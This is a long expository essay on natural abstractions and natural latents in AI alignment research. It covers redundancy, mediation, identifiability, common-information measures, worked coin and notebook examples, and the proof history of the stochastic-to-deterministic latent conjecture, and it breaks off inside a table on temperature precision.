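# Why real-world latent variables meet every criterion for natural abstraction at once, and how synthetic data can separate the criteria

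## What would make a latent variable a natural abstraction?

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model posits to explain data and that nobody observes directly. Temperature is an example. A complete record of a gas would list the position and velocity of every molecule but not the temperature, yet that single number accounts for most of what distant parts of the gas have in common. A natural abstraction is, roughly, a latent that many different learners would come to use if they studied the same world. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), built a research programme around the idea. He reasoned that human goals concern trees and other people rather than atoms, so a machine needs something like the human concepts before anyone can direct it toward those goals.

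Researchers agree much less on what makes a latent natural. Some look for latents that a learner can infer from many separate parts of the data. Others look for a latent that carries all the predictive information and nothing else, one that is simple, or one that the data determine uniquely. Temperature and most of the other stock examples have all of these properties.

### Same predictions, different latents

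Learners may not have to converge, because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions while differing completely in their inner workings. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, express this in terms of probability. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a model of the same environment, and the two models assign the same probability to everything the agents could observe. Nothing so far guarantees that anyone could translate the latents in Alice's model into those in Bob's.

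Two people could model the same two distant chunks of a gas very differently. Alice's latent is the temperature, and she treats the chunks as independent given the temperature. Bob's latent is the full molecular state of the left-hand chunk, and his model draws the right-hand chunk from its distribution given that state. Alice tracks one number and Bob tracks an enormous number of them, but no measurement of the two chunks could favour one model over the other.

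In practice, people seem to end up like Alice, and with the same latents as each other. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples. A one-megabyte image file can hold any of 2^8,000,000 patterns of bits, and a child who considered every possible way of sorting them into dogs and non-dogs would need a label for nearly every one. So the child must already have a short list of candidate concepts before anyone says "dog", and the speaker must have much the same list. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence from neural networks. Researchers have found apparent counterparts of human concepts in them, and engineers can sometimes merge networks and still get a working system.

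The best-known claim of this kind about networks is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for a given input. The hypothesis is that representations grow more alike as networks grow larger, even when one network processes images and the other processes text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the representations converge to.

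"Overwhelming" now looks too strong. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. The chance level of a typical global score grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in the representation and n is the number of inputs compared. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, which is higher by chance for deeper networks because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues measured the chance level by repeatedly shuffling the pairing between inputs, then rescaled the scores against it. Most of the global convergence disappeared. The representations still matched in which inputs lay close to which others, but not in the distances between those neighbours. Two networks could both place a spaniel closer to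 a terrier than to a lorry without strictly sharing any latent.

Other results are mixed as well. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, lists image-recognition networks that develop similar circuits and classify examples in a similar order. It also lists a 2023 experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda on small mathematical tasks, in which networks with the same architecture and the same order of training data learned different representations. Convergence is common enough to need an explanation, but it is partial, and some of it may occur because most of these networks learn from photographs and text that people made.

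### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The usual statement of the hypothesis has three parts, which the explanatory post *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* calls abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. Abstractability is the claim that the information about a physical system that matters far away from it fits in a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, an engineer can predict how a box of gas will push on a distant piston from the gas's pressure and a few other quantities, ignoring the molecules. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners, with different architectures, will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

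The parts can fail separately. A world could have excellent summaries that no human language has a word for, or so many equally good ones that each learner picked a different one. Abstractability is the least contentious part, and convergence is the one a theory of latents has to explain.

Erik and colleagues make convergence more precise in two ways. First, they claim that each learner uses a subset of one relatively small stock of abstractions, so learners need not share all of them. One observer of a spinning gear may track its speed and another its temperature, while neither tracks the thermal jiggling of a particular atom. Second, the stock must be roughly discrete. If one learner tracked the gear's speed, another tracked speed plus a tenth of temperature, and a third tracked speed plus two tenths, their abstractions would form a continuum, and no amount of pointing would settle which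 one a word referred to.

The post *Abstractions are not Natural* objects that a creature unable to distinguish colours will never form the concept of blue, and that for any abstraction, one could probably design a creature whose senses were too coarse to support it. The subset claim answers part of this objection, since a learner may lack an abstraction without having a rival one in its place. Wentworth and Lorell handle the rest by assuming that their agents already agree on the probabilities of certain observables and on how to divide the data into them. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes a latent natural only relative to a choice of observables, so one must also explain where that choice comes from.

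Erik and colleagues also separate the claim that learners converge from Wentworth's account of what they converge on, which they call the Redundant Information Hypothesis. Learners could converge even if that hypothesis is false. Comparing it with rival accounts requires some information theory and an example small enough to compute by hand.

### A hidden bit and two records

Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and writes the result, 0 or 1, in two notebooks. Each entry is wrong with probability 1%, and the errors are independent. The two entries are the observables, X1 and X2, and the coin's result is the latent, L.

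Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(L|X1), is the average uncertainty about L that remains after reading X1. In the notebook case, a reader of X1 is right about L 99% of the time, and the formula gives 0.081 bits.

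The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other: I(X1;X2) = H(X1) − H(X1|X2). The notebooks differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%. Someone who has read one notebook therefore has 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the notebooks share 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits.

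All of this shared information comes from the coin. Once a reader knows how the coin landed, an error in one notebook doesn't help them predict an error in the other, so P(X1, X2|L) = P(X1|L) × P(X2|L). This equation defines conditional independence of X1 and X2 given L, and it is equivalent to their conditional mutual information being zero, I(X1;X2|L) = 0.

### Redundancy and minimal sufficiency

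A latent is redundant if any single observable is enough to determine it, so that H(L|Xi) is 0 or close to 0 for every i. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a "redund". Their example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which any small patch of the frame shows. In the notebook case, H(L|X1) and H(L|X2) are both 0.081 bits, so the coin is redundant to a good approximation.

This is a strong form of redundancy. A weaker form requires only that the latent can be recovered from all the other observables together when any one is lost. For example, one roll of a loaded die gives little information about its bias, while any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate as the full set. If each roll is an observable, then, the bias is redundant only in the weaker form. If the first 500 rolls are one observable and the last 500 are another, it is redundant in the strong form. Whether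 a latent passes can therefore depend on how the data are divided into observables. Wentworth's programme, with its Redundant Information Hypothesis, is the line of research that gives priority to redundancy.

Sufficiency concerns what the latent explains. A latent is a mediator if the observables are independent given it, as the notebooks are given the coin. It then contains all the information that one observable carries about another. Mediators are easy to find, however. The coin together with yesterday's weather is a mediator between the notebooks, and so is X1 on its own, since someone who already knows X1 learns nothing more about X1 by reading X2. (Bob's model of the gas used this trick.) The interesting mediators contain no unnecessary information. A latent is minimal sufficient if it is a mediator and a function of every other mediator, so that anyone who knows the value of any mediator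 can work out the value of this one.

The notebook case passes this test approximately. X1 is a mediator, and someone who knows X1 can work out the coin to within H(L|X1), or 0.081 bits. This is also the measure of redundancy, which is not a coincidence, since a theorem of Wentworth and Lorell extends the result to every mediator, with a somewhat larger tolerance. They reserve the name "natural latent" for a latent that is both a mediator and a redund. Classical statistics gives priority to minimal sufficiency, looking for the smallest summary of a sample that preserves what the sample reveals about an unknown quantity. So does the related information bottleneck method in machine learning, which compresses one variable while keeping what it tells about another.

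Mediation and redundancy both depend on a fixed list of observables, and the latent must apply to every observable on the list. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows different latents to apply to different groups of observables, and *A Summary of Condensation* presents it as another answer to when two agents will use the same latents.

### Simplicity and identifiability

People call a latent "simple" in two senses. It can have a short description, meaning that its value or the rule that defines it takes few bits to write down. It can also be easy to compute, meaning that a learner can get it from the data in few steps. A latent can be simple in one sense but not the other. For example, whether a 600-digit number has an even or odd number of prime factors is a single bit with a one-line definition, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it for numbers in general. The coin in the notebook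 case is simple in both senses, since its value is one bit and a learner can estimate it by copying either notebook.

Theories of learning as compression treat simplicity as the main criterion. For example, the 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the fact that computation uses energy in every physical system, so all learners are under pressure to save bits. An apple described at the level of physics has on the order of 10^25 degrees of freedom. Treating it as one object with a position and a momentum replaces nearly all of them with a handful of variables, and the essay predicts that animal brains, video compression software and image-recognition networks will all arrive at this simpler description.

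A latent is identifiable if the probability distribution of the observables determines it, up to a stated set of harmless changes. Some changes must be allowed because no data could rule them out. For example, a model of coin flips fits equally well whether it writes 1 for heads or for tails, and a horizontal coordinate can run in either direction. *DSReg* (2026), a paper on learning the state of a simulated world, allows changes in the order and signs of the latents. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) also allows any invertible rescaling of each latent separately, so it treats Celsius and Fahrenheit as equivalent. Allowing rotations would do harm, because each variable a learner recovers could then mix two latents, such as an object's height and its brightness.

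Even with these allowances, identifiability needs assumptions about how the data arose. In the notebook case, the joint distribution of two binary entries has three free parameters, but a general model with a hidden bit has five, namely the probability that the bit is 1 and, for each notebook, the chance that its entry is 1 when the bit is 0 and when the bit is 1. Many different settings therefore produce the same data, which is a small example of Quine's problem. In one of these settings, the first notebook is never wrong, the second is wrong 1.98% of the time, and the hidden bit differs from the real coin in one toss out of a hundred.

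Now suppose the modeller knows that the coin is fair and that both notebooks have the same error rate, e. Then 2e(1 − e) must equal 0.0198, so e is either 1% or 99%, and these are the same model with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. More generally, *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) points out that recovering every latent is ill-posed without extra information, such as a restriction on the functions that link latents to data, or data from several different distributions.

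More observed variables also help. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, proved that if a model leaves the distribution of its latents flexible, exact identifiability fails almost everywhere, meaning that distinct settings arbitrarily close together give identical data. They also proved that the range of settings compatible with the same data shrinks like exp{−c(log p)²} as the number p of observed variables grows, faster than any power of p. As with redundancy, the useful version of the criterion is approximate.

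Causal representation learning, which tries to recover the causes behind a set of data, treats identifiability as the main criterion. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) applies identifiability to convergence and divides it into two properties. A model is statistically identifiable if every training run that reaches the best possible score yields the same representation, up to the stated changes and some small error. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches a latent in the process that generated the data. Statistical identifiability already amounts to convergence, but only among copies of one kind of model with one training objective. The natural abstraction hypothesis covers many kinds of learners, and proving statistical identifiability for each kind would not show that they agree with one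 another.

### The confound

Temperature meets the criteria from all of these lines of research. It can be estimated from any large chunk of a gas at equilibrium, and distant chunks are independent given it. It is a single number, computed as a simple average over the molecules, and under modest assumptions the statistics of the gas determine it up to the choice of scale. If ten networks of different designs learned to predict the gas and all ten represented its temperature, that would be good evidence for convergence, but it wouldn't show what caused it. Any one of the four criteria, or any combination of them, could be responsible, which makes fifteen hypotheses with the same prediction.

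More examples of the same sort would not help, just as a doctor cannot tell which of four drugs cured her patients if every patient took all four. Real-world variables that are not natural abstractions offer little contrast either, because they tend to lack all the properties at once. For example, the velocity of one molecule cannot be inferred from a distant chunk of the gas, so it is not redundant, and for the same reason it is not part of the smallest summary that links the chunks.

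*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that agreement among learners may reflect the pressures they share rather than structure in the world, much as sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both must move fast through water. Its main example is image recognition. Standard networks and people give the same names to ordinary photographs, but when someone adds a faint, carefully designed pattern of noise, the network confidently reports a toaster where people still see an apple. The network's concept of an apple had always differed from people's, but only unnatural images exposed the difference. Fort and colleagues required a classifier to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. To fool that classifier, an attacker had to make changes that people could recognise too, such as drawing a dark ridge on a cloud to turn it into a mountain.

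The same approach can work for the four criteria if somebody designs the data. In the notebook case, the obvious thing to vary is the error rate. Raising it from 1% to 30% leaves a reader of one notebook with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so the coin is no longer redundant. The coin is still simple, since it is one bit with a one-line definition. It is also still identifiable on the earlier assumptions, because the notebooks now differ 42% of the time and only error rates of 30% and 70% fit that figure. The coin is still a mediator but no longer a minimal one, because X1 is also still a mediator and now gives little information about the coin. Noise therefore separates redundancy from simplicity and identifiability, but redundancy and minimal sufficiency fail together.

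## When do redundancy and minimal sufficiency pick out the same latent?

In the notebook case, the noise that stopped the coin from being redundant also stopped it from being minimal sufficient. The same would happen in any data set that has a natural latent, because a theorem of Wentworth and Lorell shows that redundancy and minimality are then the same condition among mediators. Data that separate the two criteria must therefore have no natural latent.

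### Any mediator determines any redund

If M is a mediator between X1 and X2, and R is a redund, then M determines R. Given M, X1 and X2 are independent. R can be computed from either one alone, and the two results are always equal. Independent variables can always be equal only if they are constant, so for any given value of M, R can take only one value.

Real latents satisfy both conditions only approximately. The theorem for that case is an inequality:

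H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

The left side is the uncertainty about the redund that remains given the mediator. On the right, the first term is the mediation error, the number of bits that the observables still share given M. The other two terms are the redundancy errors, one for each observable.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the result by manipulating diagrams of dependence, but two steps of ordinary information theory are enough. The first step splits the uncertainty about R into a part that X1 would remove and a part that would remain:

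H(R|M) = I(R;X1|M) + H(R|M,X1)

The last term is at most H(R|X1), because knowing M as well cannot increase the average uncertainty. The second step uses the fact that X1 reveals at least as much about R and X2 together as it does about R alone:

I(R;X1|M) ≤ I(X2;X1|M) + I(R;X1|M,X2)

The last term is at most H(R|X2), since nobody can learn more about R than they were missing. Adding the pieces gives the inequality. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, a mediator leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redund. In the notebook case, the coin's redundancy errors are 0.081 bits each, so any exact mediator Bob chooses leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the coin. Adding more observables does not loosen the bound, because the proof uses only two.

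A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator, and it determines every redund, which makes it the largest redund. Two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other. If Alice and Bob each use one, a translation between their latents must exist, although they may have trouble writing it down.

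The converse of the first result also holds. Suppose Alice's mediator is a function of every other mediator, as minimal sufficiency requires. X1 and X2 are both mediators, so her latent must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which makes it a redund. No data set, even a synthetic one, can therefore contain a mediator that is minimal in this sense but not redundant.

Being the largest redund is a much weaker property. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* explains why every pair of observables with finitely many values has a largest redund. Let Z be the redund with the most entropy, and let Y be any other. The pair (Z, Y) is also a redund, since each observable determines both parts. The pair cannot have more entropy than Z, so Z determines Y. But Z may be useless. A reader of one notebook can never be certain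 what the other contains, so the only exact redund for the notebooks is a constant, which explains none of the agreement between the entries.

### The shared constraint

An exact natural latent L can be recovered from X1 by a function f1 and from X2 by a function f2, so f1(X1) = f2(X2) in every case that can occur. Wentworth and Lorell call this equation a deterministic constraint between the observables. Their condition for a natural latent to exist is that X1 and X2 are independent given the value of some such constraint. That value is then a natural latent.

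The condition is easy to see in a table of probabilities with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. If a natural latent exists, we can reorder the rows and columns so that all the probability lies in separate blocks along the diagonal. Within each block, X1 and X2 are independent. The latent is the label of the block.

Take two strings of random bits that agree in their first k places and are independent in the remaining k. The shared half is an exact natural latent. With k = 1, the joint probability table has sixteen cells, of which eight are empty and eight have probability 1/8 each. The filled cells form two square blocks, one for each value of the shared bit.

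Dependent observables can have an exact natural latent only if some cells are empty. If every combination of X1 and X2 can occur, then f1 and f2 must agree on all of them, so both functions must be constant. A constant is a mediator only if the observables are independent. So an arbitrarily small amount of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent, as it does in the notebooks.

### Two measures of common information

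Information theorists were comparing redunds with mediators, under other names, in the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner defined one kind of common information in 1973, and Aaron Wyner defined another in 1975. The Gács–Körner common information, K, is the entropy of the largest redund. Wyner's common information, C, is the least information that any mediator W can contain about the pair of observables, or the minimum of I(X1,X2;W). Mutual information always lies between the two:

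K ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C

Each gap is the error of a particular latent. Let Z be the largest redund. Since anyone can read Z from either observable, it accounts for H(Z) bits of what they share, and the rest is its mediation error:

I(X1;X2) − K = I(X1;X2|Z)

Now let W be the mediator that achieves Wyner's minimum. Expanding I(X1,X2;W) with the chain rule, and using the fact that W is a mediator, gives

C − I(X1;X2) = I(W;X1|X2) + I(W;X2|X1)

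Each term on the right measures how much one observable reveals about W once the other is known. So the first gap measures how far the best redund falls short of being a mediator, and the second measures how far the best mediator falls short of being redundant.

If a natural latent exists, both gaps are zero, because it is the largest redund and also achieves Wyner's minimum. Conversely, if either gap is zero, a natural latent exists. If the first gap is zero, Z is a mediator and hence natural. If the second gap is zero, each observable alone gives the same probabilities for W as the two together. Either observable then determines those probabilities, so they are a redund. They also contain all the information in the data about W, which implies that they make the observables independent, just as W does. The probabilities are therefore a natural latent.

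The gaps can be large, as when X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of it that is wrong 11% of the time. The combinations 00 and 11 have probability 0.445 each, and 01 and 10 have probability 0.055 each. All four can occur, so K = 0. Let h(p) be the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p. Given X1, the remaining uncertainty about X2 is h(0.11) = 0.50 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits.

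By Wyner's criterion, the best mediator is a hidden fair bit, and X1 and X2 are unreliable copies of it, as in the notebook case. Each copy is wrong with probability a, so the two copies disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). This must equal 0.11, which gives a = 0.058. The hidden bit contains 1 + h(0.11) − 2h(0.058) = 1 + 0.50 − 0.64 = 0.86 bits of information about the pair. Every mediator therefore contains at least 0.86 bits, while the largest redund contains none.

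| Observables | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strings sharing k bits, otherwise independent | k | k | k |
| Notebooks, each wrong 1% of the time | 0 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Fair bit and a copy wrong 11% of the time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Notebooks, each wrong 30% of the time | 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The Gács–Körner common information K is the same for notebooks that almost always agree and notebooks that agree only slightly more often than chance. K is therefore a poor guide to approximate natural latents, and the same fragility causes problems in natural data. Wyner's common information changes smoothly, and for the more accurate notebooks it is only 0.12 bits above the mutual information.

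The post on maximum redunds describes the same gap as a range of trade-offs. A latent with less entropy than the largest redund can take in more shared information without adding redundancy error. A latent with more entropy than the smallest mediator can lose some of its content and still mediate. Between those limits, reducing mediation error increases redundancy error. For the bit and its copy, the range runs from 0 bits to at least 0.86 bits. When a natural latent exists, the range is a single point.

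### Sufficiency in each direction

In classical statistics, a minimal sufficient statistic of a variable must be a function of every other sufficient statistic of that variable, but it need not be a function of every mediator. One always exists for variables with finitely many values. If we group all the values of X1 that lead to the same predictions about X2, the group's label, T1, is the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2. Swapping the roles gives T2, the minimal sufficient statistic of X2 for X1. Both are mediators, but they are often different latents.

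For example, someone rolls a fair die, and a lamp is supposed to light when the result is even but does the wrong thing 10% of the time. Let X1 be the number on the die and X2 the state of the lamp. A person predicting the lamp from the die needs to know only whether the number is even, so T1 is the parity of the roll. A person predicting the die from the lamp needs to know whether the lamp is lit, so T2 is the state of the lamp. T1 and T2 disagree on one roll in ten. If the lamp worked perfectly, T1 and T2 would always agree, and parity would be an exact natural latent.

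In general, T1 and T2 determine each other exactly when a natural latent exists. If they do, T1 is a function of X2 as well as of X1, so it is a redund as well as a mediator, and therefore natural. Conversely, suppose L is a natural latent. T1 is a mediator, so it determines L. L is also a function of X1 that preserves all of X1's information about X2, and T1 is the smallest such function, so L determines T1. The same argument applies to T2, so T1 and T2 determine each other.

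The bit and its unreliable copy fail this test, because T1 is X1 and T2 is X2. A learner that compresses the first bit to predict the second would keep X1, and one that compresses the second to predict the first would keep X2. A learner that kept only what it could read with certainty from both would keep nothing. Without a natural latent, then, redundancy picks out a single latent, while the one that minimal sufficiency picks out depends on what the learner has to predict.

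### Strong and weak redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with a coin whose unknown bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches are the observables. The bias is an exact mediator because the batches are independent given the bias. The majority result of the first batch is an approximate redund.

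The first batch determines its own majority result, so one redundancy error is zero. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the first batch's majority remains uncertain for about 6% of coins, and each of those contributes roughly one bit.

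The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority result to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Using the two redundancy errors separately, as in the inequality above, reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits. Predicting one batch from the other involves sampling error in both batches, while predicting it from the bias involves sampling error in only one, so the range of values that leave the majority uncertain is narrower by a factor of √2.

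The example works because Carol put the flips into two large batches. If each flip were its own observable, the majority result would be redundant only in the weak sense that we can recover it from all the flips but one. This weaker property is still enough to prove that an exact mediator determines an exact redund. The flips are independent given the mediator, so we can replace them one at a time until the whole sequence is different. No single replacement changes the redund, so its value must depend only on the mediator.

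In the approximate case, however, each replacement adds an error. Suppose Carol flips the coin 1,001 times, so there can be no tie. Any 1,000 of the flips determine the majority unless they split evenly. An even split has probability 1/1,001 and leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the weak redundancy error is 1/1,001 of a bit. But the proof adds up 1,001 such errors, for a total of one bit. This bound is useless, because the majority never has more than one bit of uncertainty.

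Grouping the same flips into two batches of about 500 gives redundancy errors of about 0.04 bits each and a bound of 0.08 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping for this reason. Two good observables are enough for strong redundancy, however many others there are, but the guarantee from weak redundancy gets worse as the number of observables grows. A latent that seems almost perfectly redundant may therefore have no useful guarantee.

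### Latents that vary continuously

Carol's majority result is a good redund but a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits, and the majority result accounts for less than one bit of that. A coin that gave 900 heads in the first batch will probably give about 900 in the second, but knowing only that heads won is not enough to predict this. The bias explains everything the batches share, but it is not a redund under the definition used so far. An exact bias has infinitely many decimal places, and no finite number of flips determines them all, so H(bias|X1) is infinite.

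One solution is coarse-graining, which means rounding the latent until each observable determines its value. Suppose Carol records which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the proportion of heads in the first batch. The second batch leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the tenth (the redundancy error), mostly from coins near one of the nine boundaries. Given the tenth, the batches still share about 1.0 bit (the mediation error), compared with 2.9 bits given only the majority result. The two errors add up to about 1.4 bits for the tenths and 3.0 bits for the majority result. Finer rounding would reduce the mediation error further, but it would add boundaries and so increase the redundancy error.

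Rounding changes what "approximately determined" has to mean. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines Y as approximately determined by X if the conditional entropy of Y given X is close to zero, and leaves open whether this matches other readings of the phrase. If ε bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess of Y from X is wrong with probability at most ε/2, so low conditional entropy implies that Y can be guessed reliably. The converse can fail when Y has an enormous number of possible values. A guess may be right 99% of the time and still leave many bits of uncertainty on average, if Y could be almost anything in the other 1% of cases.

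The alternative to coarse-graining is to weaken the definition. A latent L is a stochastic natural latent if it is approximately a mediator and if I(L;X1|X2) and I(L;X2|X1), the same two terms as in Wyner's gap, are both small. Each observable then adds little to what the other reveals about L, but L can remain uncertain even given both. Replacing these terms with H(L|X1) and H(L|X2) gives the definition of a deterministic natural latent. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one.

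For Carol's coin, the exact bias has a mediation error of zero and stochastic redundancy errors of about half a bit each, because a second batch of the same size narrows the estimate by a factor of √2, and log₂√2 is one half. Longer batches don't reduce this error, but the information the batches share grows by about 1.7 bits for each tenfold increase in their length, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of it. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) describes a similar coin with its bias written on a label. The full label is approximately a stochastic natural latent. Its first binary digit, which shows roughly whether the coin favours heads, is approximately a deterministic natural latent.

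Under the stochastic definition, someone can attach a few random digits to an exact natural latent and still have a stochastic natural latent, although nobody else could reproduce the digits. An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, from March 2025, used stochastic latents, so it could guarantee only that Alice's latent adds nothing about the data once Bob's is known. Bob might still be unable to work out the value of Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell later rewrote the paper around deterministic latents because the earlier guarantee was less satisfying and needed a caveat throughout.

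### From stochastic to deterministic

The choice of definition would matter much less if every good stochastic natural latent came with a good deterministic one. This is always true in the exact case, by the argument about the probabilities of W. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case, and in August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists").

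The first step of that proof was to resample a stochastic latent using only one of the observables, which makes one of the redundancy conditions exact. A lemma was supposed to guarantee that this increased the other errors by no more than a small factor. The next steps were to improve the resampled latent until none of its errors could be reduced without increasing another, and then to merge all values that implied the same distribution for an observable. The deterministic latent was the label of the merged group.

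A comment on the post gives an everyday example of the intended result. Temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. If the mirror fogs at the same temperatures at which the person gets goose pimples, someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin. Each observation reveals only whether the temperature is above or below the shared threshold, and the construction would merge the temperatures into those two groups.

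The lemma was false. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) found the flaw after about twenty hours of working through the proof, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The lemma used an approximation that assumes distributions are close to each other, and the construction could violate that assumption for rare outcomes. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error introduced by resampling was unbounded. This invalidated the proof but left the conjecture open, since a good deterministic latent might exist even if resampling could not produce it.

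Harwood and Gillen then looked for counterexamples to the conjecture itself. They compared the smallest total error across mediation and both redundancy conditions for deterministic latents with the smallest for stochastic latents. For pairs of binary observables, the largest ratio they found was about 1.82. For observables with three values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79, although their search often got stuck on poor solutions.

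The example of a bit and a copy that is wrong 11% of the time is almost exactly their worst case. A constant latent is perfectly redundant but leaves all 0.50 bits of mutual information unexplained. A latent that copies X1 is a perfect mediator, but someone who sees only X2 still has 0.50 bits of uncertainty about it. No deterministic latent does better, but a stochastic one can. When the two bits agree, it takes their value with a 5% chance of error, and when they disagree, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its three errors total about 0.275 bits, so the best deterministic latent's total error is about 1.82 times as large.

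Harwood and Gillen hoped to build a proof on these simple latents, since a constant or a copy always achieves a total error no greater than the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). A commenter replied with the example of the strings that share k bits, where all three quantities equal k but the shared half is an exact natural latent. Any general proof therefore has to account for structure that neither a constant nor a copy can capture.

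On 11 August 2026, Lorell (2026) published a proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, using language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem states that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic function of the data has a total error at most C times that of the best stochastic latent, where C is the same for every distribution. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771, whereas the failed proof would have given 9.

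A proof written largely by machines might establish something subtly different from the intended claim. Another researcher had already formalised the conjecture independently, and reported that Lorell's proof, with a little connecting code, also settled that version. By late August, contributors had reported reducing the constant to 698 and then to 96. One had also reported a proof that the constant cannot be lower than 1.948, so there are worse cases than Harwood and Gillen's. A further machine-checked proof extends the result to any number of observables, for weak and strong redundancy and everything in between. Its bound depends on the number of observables.

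A stronger version, which holds the mediation error fixed and limits only the growth in redundancy error, is false. One of the contributors had proposed it, and another commenter posted a counterexample written by the AI model Claude Opus 5, which again uses a fair bit and an unreliable copy. The stochastic latent equals X1 with some small probability λ and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is slightly less than the full mutual information, and its redundancy error is λ times H(X1|X2). A constant latent has slightly too much mediation error to qualify, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least H(X1|X2). The redundancy error of any qualifying deterministic latent is therefore at least 1/λ times that of the stochastic one, and this ratio grows without limit as λ shrinks. The counterexample works because a stochastic latent can mix two options at random, which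 a deterministic latent can't do. The contributor who had proposed the stronger version agreed that it fails.

So the conjecture is true, but the current constant is too large for the theorem to be informative about most noisy data. For two binary observables, either a constant or a copy always has a total error of half a bit or less. With C = 96, the theorem improves on that only when the best stochastic latent has a total error below about 0.005 bits. The proof is also not constructive, so someone who finds a very good stochastic latent in a data set knows that a good deterministic one exists but still has to search for it.

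## Why are temperature and object position both redundant and sufficient?

Even the slightest noise can rule out an exact natural latent, but temperature and position still come very close to being one. In both cases, one physical process makes a few quantities consistent across every part of a system, so those quantities are redundant. Another process scrambles any other information that distant parts might have shared, which makes the same quantities a mediator.

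### How the parts of a gas come to agree

In a sealed, insulated box of helium, collisions pass energy from atom to atom while the total stays the same. Suppose two chunks of the gas, with N atoms each, share a fixed total energy. Each chunk has 3N velocity components, so the number of ways to arrange them grows with the chunk's energy E as E^(3N/2). If the chunks have energies E1 and E2, the number of arrangements for the pair is proportional to E1^(3N/2) × E2^(3N/2), which is largest when the two energies are equal.

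The peak is extremely sharp. If N is 10^20, which is about four cubic centimetres of gas at room temperature and pressure, moving one millionth of the first chunk's energy to the second multiplies the number of arrangements by (1 − 10^−12)^(1.5 × 10^20), or about e^(−150,000,000). Collisions carry the gas from one arrangement to another more or less at random, so in practice both chunks always have almost exactly the same energy per atom. In a gas of single atoms, the average energy per atom is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so temperature is just this energy in other units.

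The shared latent depends on what the parts can exchange. Two gases on either side of a sliding wall exchange volume, so their pressures become equal. If the wall also blocks heat, their temperatures can stay different for a long time. Pressure is then redundant across the two gases, while each temperature is redundant only within its own gas.

### How precisely a chunk fixes the temperature

A single atom is a poor thermometer, because its energy varies around the average with a standard deviation of √(3/2) kT, or 82% of the average. Averaging over N independent atoms divides this error by √N, so the relative error in the temperature is

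ΔT/T = √(2/(3N))

*Variance and Higher-Order Moments in Computational Fluctuating Hydrodynamics with Multiplicative Noise* (2026) gives the general formula √(2/(fN)), where f is the number of independent ways each particle can hold energy. For single atoms, f is 3, one for each direction of motion.

| Atoms in the chunk | Relative error | Error at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
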